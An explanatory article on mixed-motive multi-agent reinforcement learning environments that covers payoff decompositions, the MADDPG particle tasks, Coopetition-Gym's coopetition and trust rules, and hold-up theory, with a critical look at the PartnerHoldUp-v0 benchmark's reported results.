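# Mixed cooperative-competitive multi-agent environments and why they are hard to benchmark

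## What makes an environment both cooperative and competitive?

A mixed-motive environment is a simulated world in which several agents act at the same time and their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, build these environments to study when the programs work together and when they exploit one another. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses level-based foraging as a running example, in which robots move around a grid and collect items. Each robot and item has a skill level, and a group of robots standing next to an item can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. Suppose two level-1 robots share a grid with one level-1 item and one level-2 item. Either robot can collect the level-1 item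 alone, but they must work together to collect the level-2 item.

Whether the robots compete depends on which of them receive rewards. If every robot receives +1 whenever any robot collects an item, it does not matter who reaches the small item first, and the task is fully cooperative. If only the robots that took part in a collection receive a reward, as in the version that Albrecht and colleagues use for their experiments, each robot has a reason to race for the small item and to wait for its rival at the large one. The map and the rules of movement are the same in both versions.

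### The basic terms

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. In foraging, one agent controls each robot. An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action or probabilities over actions. The usual model of the environment is a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a function that gives the probability of each next state once all agents have acted, and a payoff function for each agent. If the agents see only part of the state, the game is partially observable.

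A payoff is what the environment's rules give an agent, and a reward is the number its learning algorithm maximises. The two are equal in most environments, but a designer can make them differ. An agent's return is the sum of γ^t · r_t over every step t of an episode (one run of the game), where r_t is the agent's reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

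The smallest Markov games have one state and end after one step. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected return against given policies of the other agents. In this table, defection is the best response to either choice, since it earns 5 instead of 3 against cooperation and 1 instead of 0 against defection. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest. Mutual defection is the only one here. A Pareto improvement is a change that raises at least one agent's expected return without lowering any other's, such as the move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Social welfare is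 the sum of the agents' expected returns. It is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one does and 2 when neither does, so the only equilibrium has the lowest social welfare in the table.

In independent learning, each agent learns only from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Centralised training lets the learning algorithm use information about all the agents, but each agent's finished policy still acts only on that agent's observations. A self-play test scores an agent with the partners it trained with, and a cross-play test scores it with partners that trained separately. Albrecht and colleagues also use "self-play" to mean training in which all agents run the same learning algorithm or even the same policy.

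### Splitting a payoff table in two

Any two-player payoff table is the sum of a purely cooperative table and a purely competitive one. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, write the split as follows. If a cell of the table pays a to the first player and b to the second, then

a = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2

b = (a + b)/2 − (a − b)/2

The average, (a + b)/2, is identical for both players, so it is their common interest. Half the difference, (a − b)/2, goes to one player and comes out of the other's pocket, so it is their conflict. The Prisoner's Dilemma splits like this, with the row player's number first:

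| Choices | Payoffs | Common-interest part | Conflict part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Row cooperates, column defects | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, +2.5 |
| Row defects, column cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | +2.5, −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the players faced only the common-interest part, both would cooperate, because cooperating gains 0.5 against a cooperator (3 instead of 2.5) and 1.5 against a defector (2.5 instead of 1). If they faced only the conflict part, both would defect, because defecting gains 2.5 whatever the other does. The dilemma arises because the incentive to defect is stronger, so in the full game defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

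Multiplying the conflict part of this Prisoner's Dilemma by a number k, while leaving the common-interest part alone, changes the balance between them. Above k = 0.6 the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. Between 0.2 and 0.6 defection is the better choice only against a cooperator, which turns the game into Chicken, where each player wants to be the one who does not yield. Below 0.2 cooperation is best whatever the other player does. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) make the more general point that the balance of cooperation and competition in mixed-motive games is a matter of degree, and that equilibrium behaviour changes in kind as the balance shifts.

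The split also works when the players are unequal. In an example from Kalai and Kalai, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they share the customers equally if they park in the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. The common-interest part is largest when the first vendor goes to the beach and the second to the airport, for a total of $680, or $340 each. The conflict part, played as a separate game, is worth $100 to the first vendor and −$100 to the second. Adding the two parts gives $440 and $240. Since the first vendor earns $600 at the beach, it would have to pay the second $160. The proposal therefore assumes binding agreements and side payments, and few learning environments offer either. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai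 and Kalai, 2013) develops the same split into a fuller theory of such bargains.

Splitting a game into a common-interest part and a conflict part shows which incentives align the players and which oppose them, but the relative sizes of the parts are a poor measure of how cooperative the game is. Adding 100 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma greatly enlarges the common-interest part but gives no player a new reason to cooperate. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) addresses this by using four components instead of two, one of which contains the payoffs that don't affect anyone's choice. A three-action example in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) shows the same problem. Its common-interest part looks substantial, but most of it is a table whose entries are just a row number plus a column number, and the rest is a copy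 of the conflict part scaled down to a quarter. Paying one player in cents and the other in dollars also changes the split without changing any best response.

### Two meanings of "mixed"

Lowe, Wu and colleagues popularised the phrase "mixed cooperative-competitive" in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), which introduced a centralised-training algorithm called MADDPG. They tested it on six tasks in what researchers now call the multi-agent particle environment, a two-dimensional world where agents move among landmarks and, in some tasks, broadcast messages.

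| Task | Who takes part | What they are paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative communication | A speaker that knows which of three landmarks is the target, and a listener that can move but does not know | The listener's closeness to the target |
| Cooperative navigation | A team and a set of landmarks | Covering every landmark, with a penalty for collisions |
| Keep-away | A team that knows the target landmark, and adversaries that do not but can push the team away | Closeness to the target, on both sides |
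| Physical deception | A team that knows the target, and one adversary that does not | Team: its nearest member's closeness to the target, less a penalty when the adversary is close. Adversary: its own closeness |
| Predator-prey | Several slow predators, one faster prey, and obstacles | Predators gain from each collision with the prey; the prey loses |
| Covert communication | Alice sends Bob a message, using a key only they know; Eve listens in | Alice and Bob: Bob recovers the message and Eve does not. Eve: recovering it |

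The first two tasks have no adversary. The other four set a team against one or more opponents. Predator-prey is "mixed" in the sense that the predators cooperate with each other and compete with the prey, but any two agents have either the same goal or opposite goals. No agent in any of the six tasks has reason both to work with another agent and to take something from it.

Level-based foraging with individual rewards is mixed in a different sense from predator-prey, because it has no teams. An agent needs another robot's help to collect the large item, but that same robot may beat it to the small one, so every pair is partly aligned and partly opposed. The difference is clear when the split into common-interest and conflict parts is applied to one pair at a time, with everyone else's policy held fixed. For two predators, the conflict part is zero. For a predator and its prey, the common-interest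 part gives neither of them anything to work towards. For two foraging robots, both parts affect what each should do.

The second sense is the one that fits the term "mixed-motive". It covers coopetition, where firms create value together and compete over how to divide it; partner hold-up, where one party invests in a relationship and the other then uses its bargaining power to take part of the return; and shared resources, where harvesters draw on a stock that overuse destroys. In all three cases, an agent that treats its partner as only a teammate or only an enemy will get something wrong.

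Papers often conflate the two senses, and they classify the particle environment in different ways. Pant and Yu list it among cooperative benchmarks. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VS-BENCH*, a set of ten games for testing models that read both images and text, classify it as competitive. Agents Lab's *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, an overview of the field's test environments, calls it mixed, but uses the word to mean that the software supports more than one type of task. (Game theorists also use "mixed" to describe an equilibrium in which players randomise, whatever their motives.) Treasure collection, a later task in the same software, comes closer to mixed motives. Six hunters deliver treasure to two banks, and each agent receives some individual rewards in addition to those for successful collection and deposit. Agents Lab calls this "collaborative" because the agents' final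 goals still agree.

Formal definitions do not quite settle which environments count as mixed. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes mixed-motive rewards as neither fully aligned nor strictly opposed, which captures the idea but is not a test. Xu and colleagues do give a test, under which a game is mixed-motive if, for some state and some combination of actions, the agents' rewards differ and do not add up to zero. Read literally, this admits too much, because it depends on the reward values rather than the agents' incentives. Two shops that divide a fixed market of 100 customers pass the test, though one shop's gain is always the other's loss. A predator-prey game in which three predators each gain 10 from a catch that costs the prey 10 also passes.

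The wider category of general-sum games does not help to draw the line either. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not be identical across players or add up to a constant. The category includes mixed-motive games of both kinds, but it also includes other games, such as one in which one player's payoff is always exactly twice the other's, so both players always prefer the same outcomes.

### What the pure cases offer a benchmark

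A benchmark has to measure which of two agents did better. This is easy to define in a fully cooperative game because all agents receive the same reward, so the joint policy with the highest expected return is best for every agent. Learning that policy can still be hard. Albrecht and colleagues give a coordination game in which two agents receive 10 each if they pick the same action and nothing otherwise. Besides the two equilibria in which the agents always match, there is a third in which both choose at random and receive 5 on average. Agents stuck in the third equilibrium have clearly failed, since each receives half of what it could.

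In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the players have no shared objective. Every such game with finitely many actions has a value v such that the first player can guarantee itself at least v on average, and the second can hold it to no more than v. The players may have several strategies that achieve this, but v is the same for all of them. In Rock-Paper-Scissors v is 0, and a player who picks each action a third of the time gets 0 on average against any opponent. The same holds for finite two-player zero-sum Markov games that last a limited number of steps or discount later rewards, each of which also has a value. A tester can therefore ask how far below the value the worst possible opponent could push an agent, and the answer does not depend on which opponents happened to be available. The value remains a fixed reference even in a game as large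 as chess, where, as Kalai and Kalai point out, nobody can compute it in practice.

Mixed-motive games have no single score that marks good play. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always defects plays its equilibrium policy perfectly, but against another like it scores 1, when both could have scored 3 by cooperating. Repeating the game allows many more equilibrium scores. Folk theorems show that, if players care enough about the future, almost any average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided that the game can produce them and that each player gets at least what the others cannot stop it from getting. In this Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, since a player who always defects never gets less. The most one player can average while the other still gets 1 is about 4.3. Any average score between 1 and 4.3 is therefore compatible with equilibrium play, and the score alone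 is not enough to tell whether the agent was clever, generous, or lucky in its partner.

Sometimes the players also prefer different equilibria. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to meet but prefer different places, and in the textbook's version the payoffs at the two meeting points are (10, 7) and (7, 10). Both outcomes are equilibria, and neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. Their social welfare is also equal, since each pair of payoffs adds up to 17.

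Welfare also doesn't measure how returns are divided among the agents. Returns of (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 3) all have a welfare of 6. Albrecht and colleagues separate them with a fairness measure, the product of the returns, which gives 5, 8 and 9. Neither measure is much use in purely cooperative or purely competitive games. With a common reward, both add nothing to the return itself, and in a two-player zero-sum game welfare is always zero. In a mixed-motive game, the two measures can rank the same agents differently, and the game doesn't determine which one to use. A designer who wants a single objective can maximise the sum of everyone's rewards, which means choosing welfare. If the aim is an equilibrium instead, there may be no way to combine the rewards into one number that leads to it.

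## How is coopetition turned into an environment?

Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff popularised the word "coopetition" in their 1996 book *Co-opetition*, which describes firms that work together to create more value and compete for shares of it. In a much-studied example, Samsung and Sony ran a joint venture, S-LCD, from 2004 to 2011 to make panels for large televisions while competing to sell their own sets.

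To turn a relationship like this into an environment, a designer has to decide what each firm can do, what its actions earn, and who gets the proceeds. Pant and Yu made these decisions in a similar way for all 20 environments in Coopetition-Gym, which they released in May 2026. Each environment has two to six agents, and episodes last 40 to 200 steps. The environments fall into four groups. In the first, which has five environments, the rules stay the same throughout an episode. The other three groups add trust, loyalty to a team, and reciprocity. The payoffs come from the first of four formal reports, *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025). The other three reports share its main title and cover the three additions.

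### One step of the game

At each step, every agent chooses a single number: its contribution a, which can be anything from zero to its endowment e. In the basic two-firm game its payoff is

payoff = e − a + 20·ln(1 + a) + α·0.65·g

The agent keeps e − a. The next term is the value it creates on its own, which grows more slowly as its contribution rises. The first unit contributed adds 13.9 to this value, and the twentieth adds slightly less than the 1 the agent gives up, so an agent with no partner would contribute 19.

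The last term is the agent's share, α, of a joint bonus. Here g is the geometric mean of the contributions, which for two agents is the square root of their product. The shares add up to 1. Pant and Yu give Samsung 0.55 and Sony 0.45, partly because Samsung owned one share more than half of the venture. If each firm has an endowment of 100 and contributes 25, it keeps 75 and creates 65.2 alone. The joint bonus is 16.25, of which Samsung gets 8.9 and Sony 7.3.

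The bonus vanishes if anyone contributes nothing, which Pant and Yu call a weakest-link property. Even a small contribution preserves part of the bonus, though. If one partner cuts its contribution from 25 to 1, the bonus falls by four-fifths in a group of two and by about two-fifths in a group of six. A self-interested agent also has no reason to contribute nothing, since it would give up the 13.9 from its own first unit. Free-riding in this game therefore means contributing somewhat too little.

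### From payoff to reward

Coopetition-Gym keeps payoff and reward separate. The interdependence weight D, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much of a partner's payoff counts towards an agent's reward.

Pant and Yu derive the weights from a list of each firm's goals. They judge how important each goal is and how hard the partner would be to replace, multiply the two scores, and add up the results. For Sony, manufacturing capacity has an importance of 0.5, and Samsung is irreplaceable (1.0). Expertise in that generation of panels has an importance of 0.4, and Samsung is nearly irreplaceable (0.9). Sony's remaining goals, worth 0.1, do not depend on Samsung. Sony's weight on Samsung is therefore 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86. Samsung's weight on Sony comes from Sony's capital (0.4 × 0.8), its guaranteed purchases (0.35 × 0.7) and its brand (0.15 × 0.5), which add up to 0.64.

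A designer can then choose among three rewards. The private reward is the agent's own payoff. The partly shared reward, which Pant and Yu call "integrated", adds D times each partner's payoff. The fully shared or "cooperative" reward is the average payoff of all the agents. Suppose defecting raises an agent's payoff by 10 and lowers its partner's by 15. The defector's reward changes as follows.

| Reward | If Samsung defects | If Sony defects |
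|---|---|---|
| Private | +10 | +10 |
| Partly shared | 10 − 0.64 × 15 = +0.4 | 10 − 0.86 × 15 = −2.9 |
| Fully shared | (10 − 15)/2 = −2.5 | (10 − 15)/2 = −2.5 |

Both firms defect under the private reward, and neither does under the fully shared reward. Under the partly shared reward, Samsung defects and Sony does not, because a firm does better by defecting whenever its gain is larger than D times its partner's loss. Changing one of the judgements behind the weights can change the outcome. Pant and Yu consider a hypothetical case in which Sony finds a second panel supplier, which halves the score for how irreplaceable Samsung's capacity is. Sony's weight drops to 0.61, so its partner's loss counts for only 9.15 and Sony defects too.

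The choice of reward also changes how much the firms contribute. Solving the one-step game with the Samsung and Sony numbers gives these equilibria:

| Reward | Samsung contributes | Sony contributes | Total payoff, endowments of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 23.3 | 22.5 | 296.0 |
| Partly shared | 26.6 | 27.4 | 296.8 |
| Fully shared | 28.6 | 28.6 | 296.9 |

Samsung contributes more under the private reward because it gets the larger share of the bonus. When the reward is partly shared, Sony contributes more because it puts more weight on its partner's payoff, although Samsung gets most of the extra payoff.

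The last column also shows that moving from selfish firms to a perfect team raises the total payoff by only 0.3%. This formula does not support Pant and Yu's claim that full cooperation beats the equilibrium by a wide margin. If both firms contribute their whole endowment of 100, the total falls to about 250. A tester who treats higher contributions as better cooperation would therefore rank some wasteful policies above sensible ones.

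It is also unclear what the weights represent. Pant and Yu insist that they are not altruism, because Sony cares how Samsung does only insofar as Sony needs Samsung to reach its own goals. But Sony can need Samsung's panels without gaining when Samsung makes money. Suppose Samsung takes 10 from Sony. Sony's partly shared reward falls by only 1.4, because 86% of Samsung's gain counts as Sony's. A real buyer with only one supplier would probably mind the loss more than a buyer with several. It seems safer to treat D as a setting a designer can adjust than as a measurement of what Sony wanted.

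Separating payoff from reward lets a researcher train the same algorithm in the same environment three times and change only the reward. In the first group of environments, this isolates the effect of sharing the reward. In the other groups, the partly shared reward also includes a term for trust, loyalty or reciprocity that the private reward leaves out, so a difference in behaviour between the two could come from the sharing or from the extra term.

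### How trust changes

In the trust environments, which include the Samsung–Sony one, an agent's past behaviour affects its later payoffs. Each agent has a trust level T, between 0 and 1, for each partner. After every step the program compares the partner's contribution with a baseline that depends on endowments and earlier contributions. It then squeezes the difference into a signal s between −1 and 1. If the signal is positive, trust rises by

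0.10 · s · (1 − T)

and if it is negative, trust falls by

0.30 · |s| · T

Pant and Yu set the rate for losing trust at three times the rate for gaining it, a ratio they take from behavioural research on how people respond to good and bad treatment. The actual change also depends on the current level of trust, T. At T = 0.5, the strongest possible signals raise trust by 0.05 or lower it by 0.15. At T = 0.9, they raise it by 0.01 or lower it by 0.27. Below T = 0.25, trust rises faster than it falls.

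A good relationship therefore recovers slowly from a single lapse. One full-strength defection lowers trust from 0.9 to 0.63, and restoring it takes 13 steps of the strongest positive signal. The Samsung–Sony environment lasts only 40 steps in Pant and Yu's experiments, so recovery would take about a third of the game.

The size of the lapse matters much less. The signal is the hyperbolic tangent of the difference, so it flattens out quickly, already reaching 0.96 when the difference is 2. If the program applies the formula to raw contributions on a scale of 0 to 100, a partner that drops from 50 to 48 does almost as much damage as one that drops to zero. An agent that falls short at all then has little reason to fall short by only a small amount.

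The project's documentation, Coopetition-Gym, gives a fuller version of the rule. Violations also damage a partner's reputation, and trust cannot rise above 1 minus that damage. The damage typically fades by 1 to 3% per step. Dependence, D, also speeds up the loss of trust by a factor of 1 + 0.5·D. With Sony's weight of 0.86, its trust in Samsung would fall 43% faster than under the basic rule.

### A platform and its developers

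One of the larger environments models a platform, such as an app store, and four developers, all of whom choose contributions for 100 steps. The developers' dependence on the platform is 0.75. The platform depends on the developers as a group but could do without any one of them.

Pant and Yu's first report analyzes a similar pair, a developer and a platform. The developer's weight on the platform is 0.84, and the platform's weight on the developer is 0.1. The second weight is debatable because they divide by the importance of app quality alone, which is 0.5, although the platform has other goals. Including those goals, as they do for Samsung and Sony, would lower the weight to 0.05 if all the importances add up to 1.

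A partly shared reward with unequal weights makes the developers, the weaker side, considerate towards the platform but leaves the platform almost as selfish as before. If a developer gives the platform's reward a weight of 0.75, it does not gain from a defection that earns it 10 and costs the platform 15, because the loss counts for 11.25. If the platform gives each of the four developers' rewards a weight of only 0.1, it still gains from a move that earns it 10 and costs each developer 15, because their combined loss of 60 counts for only 6.

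Pant and Yu describe the central problem in this environment as whether the platform takes so much, for example through commissions, that developers leave. But the platform can only choose how much to contribute, so it cannot set a commission. The joint bonus also fits poorly. With the standard geometric mean, one developer that contributes nothing reduces the bonus to zero for all five agents, even though the platform is supposed to be able to do without any one developer. A sum of contributions, which Pant and Yu list as an alternative, would avoid this, but the agents' contributions would complement each other less.

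### What one action leaves out

The missing commission is an example of a wider gap in the basic game above, which is that neither firm can compete for a larger share. The shares are set before the first step, and no action changes them. The firms' interests still conflict, because each would like the other to contribute more.

A single action can also represent strategies that a manager would regard as very different. A firm that contributes 25 to the joint factory and leaves its television prices alone takes the same action as one that contributes 25 and cuts its prices to take its partner's customers. An agent can withhold its own contribution but cannot sabotage what its partner has built. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2026), the fourth formal report, lists two more omissions: contact across several markets, where firms hold back in one market for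 fear of retaliation in another, and rivalry between coalitions whose members cooperate internally.

Restricting every environment to the same kind of action lets a researcher compare what an algorithm learns in each without wondering whether some action spaces were harder to search. The restriction also follows one side of a disagreement in management research. Some researchers place cooperation and competition at opposite ends of one scale, while others treat them as two separate scales, so that a firm can be high on both. Pant and Yu put Brandenburger and Nalebuff in the second group but use a single scale for all 20 environments, and plan a two-scale version for later.

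Pant and Yu have already tried a two-dimensional version of the Samsung–Sony environment, in which each agent chooses a contribution c and, separately, an appropriation level p between 0 and 1. The part of the bonus that the firms split shrinks by a fraction β times their average appropriation, and each agent takes an extra η·p·g. They trained two independent-learning algorithms, ISAC and IPPO, on 25 combinations of η and β, with 30 runs of each algorithm per combination.

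ISAC appropriated more when η was higher and usually less when β was higher. At the lowest β, it appropriated about 0.06 on average with η = 0.2 and 0.42 with η = 0.4. IPPO appropriated nothing in most settings. To test whether IPPO was exploring too little, Pant and Yu raised the setting that encourages random actions to 20 times its default. They did this at one combination of η and β where IPPO had stopped appropriating, and most runs still ended with no appropriation.

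The printed formula makes these results hard to interpret. It is linear in p, so the best choice in a single step is to appropriate fully or not at all. With the Samsung and Sony weights, full appropriation is best at both of the ISAC settings just mentioned. The levels of 0.06 and 0.42 must therefore come from something outside the one-step formula, such as the trust rule, or from agents that had not learned the best policy.

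For given contributions, appropriation lowers the two firms' total payoff only when β is larger than 2η, which holds in 7 of the 25 combinations. At η = 0.4 and β = 0.6, the setting that Pant and Yu use to match the model to history, two firms that both appropriate fully get 1.2g between them instead of g. In most of the tested settings, then, a firm that takes more for itself also increases the total, unlike in the usual competition over shares of a fixed amount.

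### Matching the business cases

Pant and Yu fitted four of the environments to real relationships and scored the match.

| Case | Score in the benchmark paper | Other published score |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung–Sony panel venture | 59/60 | 58/60 |
| Renault–Nissan alliance | 49/60 | |
| Apache web server project | 52/60 | |
| Apple App Store | 48/55 | 43/51 |

The scoring uses a list of 60 items, which two analysts coded independently against historical records. The environment earns points when its simulated events resemble the documented ones. The App Store totals are lower because some items did not apply.

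The Samsung–Sony score is 58/60 in the first report and in the Coopetition-Gym documentation. Pant and Yu attribute the extra point in the 59/60 score to a change during peer review, although one table in the benchmark paper still lists 58/60 beside 98.3%, the percentage for 59/60. The App Store score of 43/51 comes from the fourth report. Both differences are too small to justify different conclusions about the models.

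Pant and Yu computed equilibria from the payoff formula, so the score in their first report reflects the formula and involves no learning algorithm. In the Samsung–Sony case, contributions rose from 19.0 to 26.87, or 41%. This earned points as a match because accounts of such ventures suggested that production grew by 15 to 50%. A rival formula, in which a firm's own value is a^0.75 instead of a logarithm, produced a rise of 166% and scored 46/60.

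That target range is too wide to test the interdependence weights. The starting point of 19 is what a firm contributes with no joint bonus. With the bonus, entirely selfish firms contribute 22.9 on average, a 20% rise that is already inside the range. A perfect team would contribute 28.6, a 51% rise that is just outside it. Almost any weights between 0 and 1 would therefore have passed.

The match is looser in other respects than a score of 58 or 59 suggests. Pant and Yu cite industry estimates that the venture created 30 to 40% more value than the two firms would have created separately with similar investments, but at contributions of 26.87, the joint bonus adds about 13% to what the firms create on their own. Pant and Yu also chose the logarithm and its multiplier of 20 after trying several alternatives on the same case.

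Pant and Yu report more than 22,000 trials in support of the logarithmic formula. Most of these rerun the model with altered parameters, so they show that the formula reliably lands in the target range but don't test it against any new history. Pant and Yu call the four cases existence proofs, not predictions. A harder test would fit the model to the early years of an alliance, predict the later ones, and check whether a version with all the weights at zero does any worse.

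## What happens in a partner hold-up environment?

Hold-up occurs when one party pays for an investment that is worth most inside a particular relationship before the two sides agree how to share the return. By the time they bargain, the investor cannot get its money back, so its partner can demand a large share. An investor that expects this invests less, and both sides can end up poorer.

The basic coopetition game cannot produce a hold-up, because both firms contribute at the same time and no action changes their shares of the joint bonus. Coopetition-Gym nevertheless includes an environment called PartnerHoldUp-v0, which uses the same kind of payoff formula. Whether it contains a hold-up depends on how economists define the term.

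### Where the problem comes from

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), by Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, gives the classic account. In its example, a printer installs a press for a publisher that agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs the printer $4,000 a day to own and $1,500 to run, so the printer breaks even. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its offer to just above $3,500 and the printer will still accept, although it now loses almost $2,000 a day. The $2,000 difference between the agreed price and the next-best offer is called an appropriable quasi-rent, meaning the part of an asset's earnings that its owner could not get from any other customer.

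The best-known historical case of a hold-up is that of General Motors, which bought the car-body maker Fisher Body in 1926, supposedly to escape one. Ronald Coase reexamined the records in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000) and concluded that no hold-up had taken place. The logic of the hold-up problem does not depend on this case, but the dispute shows how hard it is for outsiders to identify a hold-up.

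A small example shows how much a hold-up can reduce the surplus from an investment. Suppose an investment of k creates a value of 20√k, but only within the relationship. The surplus, 20√k − k, is largest at k = 100, where the value is 200 and the surplus is 100. If the two parties agree on nothing in advance and split the value equally once it exists, the investor keeps 10√k but bears the whole cost, so it chooses k = 25. The value is then 100 and the surplus is 75, of which the investor gets 25 and its partner 50.

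If the investor had put in 100, it would have received 100 and gained nothing. Both parties would prefer a deal in which the partner pays between 125 and 150 for an investment of 100. The partner can promise such a payment, but once the investor has spent the money, the partner does better by insisting on an equal split.

Oliver Williamson, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), traced the problem to a drop in the number of possible partners. Many suppliers may bid for a contract, but after the winner builds tools that fit only one buyer, the two depend on each other. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), and Hart and John Moore, in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), started from the fact that no contract covers every contingency. Whoever owns an asset decides how to use it in cases the contract leaves open, which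 strengthens the owner's position in later bargaining.

### What protects an investor

Ownership helps by giving the investor an alternative. If it could earn a fraction λ of the value without its partner, and the two split equally whatever extra they gain by staying together, the investor's share rises from 1/2 to (1 + λ)/2. At λ = 0.6, it keeps 80% of the value and invests 64, and the surplus is 96. But when both sides have to invest, giving an asset to one takes it away from the other, who then has less reason to invest.

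A contract could instead fix the payment at, say, 140 for an investment of 100. This works if a court can check the investment, but often both parties can see its quality without being able to prove it. An option contract, which gives one side the right to trade at a price agreed in advance, solves some of this problem. Theorists disagree about how much it helps if the parties can renegotiate.

Repeating the game can give the partner a reason to keep a promise. Suppose the partner promises 130 for an investment of 100 in every round, and the investor permanently returns to investing 25 if the partner breaks its word. Paying 100 instead of 130 gains the partner 30 now but reduces its earnings in each later round from 70 to 50. The promise therefore holds if the discount factor is at least 0.6. It fails if both sides know which round is the last, because the partner has no reason to pay extra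 in that round, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the start.

Joint ownership, which gives each side a veto over the use of the asset, is usually a poor choice for a single deal. But Maija Halonen showed in *Reputation and the Allocation of Ownership* (2002) that it can be the best choice when partners deal repeatedly, because they lose more if the relationship breaks down.

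Being free to leave fully protects an investor only until it invests. After that, leaving means losing most of the investment's value, so the investor can credibly threaten to leave only if the partner offers it less than it would get by leaving.

In laboratory experiments, people invest more than this theory predicts for selfish players. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe (1995), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, tested a version in which the partner has all the bargaining power. One player could send any part of $10 to an anonymous partner, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the partner chose how much to return. A selfish partner would return nothing, so a selfish sender would send nothing. Trust was common, but senders lost a little on average, sending $5.16 and getting back $4.66.

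Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson found in *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004) that promises from the partner and threats from the investor also reduced the hold-up problem, and that the promises were more credible. Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz found in *Can Contracts Solve the Hold-Up Problem?* (2011) that option contracts raised investment even when the parties could renegotiate, a setting where standard theory predicts such contracts would be useless.

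A program that learns from rewards alone does not start with a human sense of fairness, but underinvestment is not inevitable even among simple adaptive players. In *Does Evolution Solve the Hold-Up Problem?* (2002), Ellingsen and Jack Robles analysed populations of players that adapt to one another's behaviour and occasionally change at random. When the two sides bargained by making simultaneous demands, investment was efficient in the long run. The closest experiments with language models use the trust game that Berg and colleagues devised. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), Xie, Chen and colleagues found that agents built on GPT-4 sent money much as people do. But their study concentrates on the sender, and a hold-up depends on what the partner does next.

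### The rules of PartnerHoldUp-v0

Pant and Yu introduce the environment with a textbook example of hold-up. A specialised supplier pays for tools, training or shared technology that it cannot use elsewhere, and the buyer then decides how much of the surplus to leave the supplier. The settings come from the environment's documentation, Coopetition-Gym's *PartnerHoldUp-v0*.

| Setting | Strong partner (buyer) | Weak partner (supplier) |
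|---|---|---|
| Endowment in each step | 120 | 80 |
| Share of the joint bonus | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Interdependence weight on the other's payoff | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Baseline contribution | 42 | 28 |

An episode lasts up to 100 steps, and in each step both partners choose their contributions at the same time. Both can see the previous contributions, the trust levels, the damage to each other's reputation and the weights. A contribution below the baseline lowers the other partner's trust, which starts at 0.55. If the weak partner's trust in the strong one falls below 0.10, the episode ends early to represent the supplier walking away. The strong partner's loss of trust in the weak one doesn't end the episode.

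It is not entirely clear that trust was active in the published experiments. Pant and Yu place PartnerHoldUp-v0 in the group of environments where the relationship between the agents never changes during an episode, which conflicts with the documented trust and exit rules. But they also report that trust collapsed in about one in seven MADDPG training runs with the partly shared reward and two in seven with the private reward, so some version of the trust rule was probably running. (They used seven runs per setting, so the difference between the rewards amounts to a single run.)

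### The reported results

Coopetition-Gym lists results for four fixed policies and two learning algorithms. IPPO uses independent learning, and MAPPO is a related algorithm with centralised training.

| Policy | Weak partner's return | Strong partner's return | Final trust | "Exploitation rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random contributions | 45.6 | 78.2 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Constant, "fair" | 62.8 | 95.4 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
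| Strong partner exploits | 38.2 | 108.3 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Weak partner plays defensively | 58.4 | 86.5 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| IPPO | 52.4 | 102.6 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| MAPPO | 64.2 | 98.2 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

It is unclear what units the returns are in. A return is normally the total over an episode, but the weak partner's returns in the table are all below 80, and the printed payoff formula gives it at least 80 in every step, whatever either partner does. The trust rule does not obviously explain the gap. In a related environment, Coopetition-Gym's *TrustDilemma-v0*, trust multiplies payoffs by a factor of at least 1, so it cannot lower them. Pant and Yu's benchmark paper reports average returns of roughly 13,000 to 70,000 for learning algorithms in the group of five environments that includes this one.

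The exploitation rate in the last column is the fraction of its endowment that the strong partner contributes, minus the same fraction for the weak partner. The rate should therefore be negative when the strong partner exploits the weak one by contributing little, yet Coopetition-Gym treats higher values as worse exploitation. Random play should average about zero, because both partners would contribute half their endowments on average, but the table lists 0.52.

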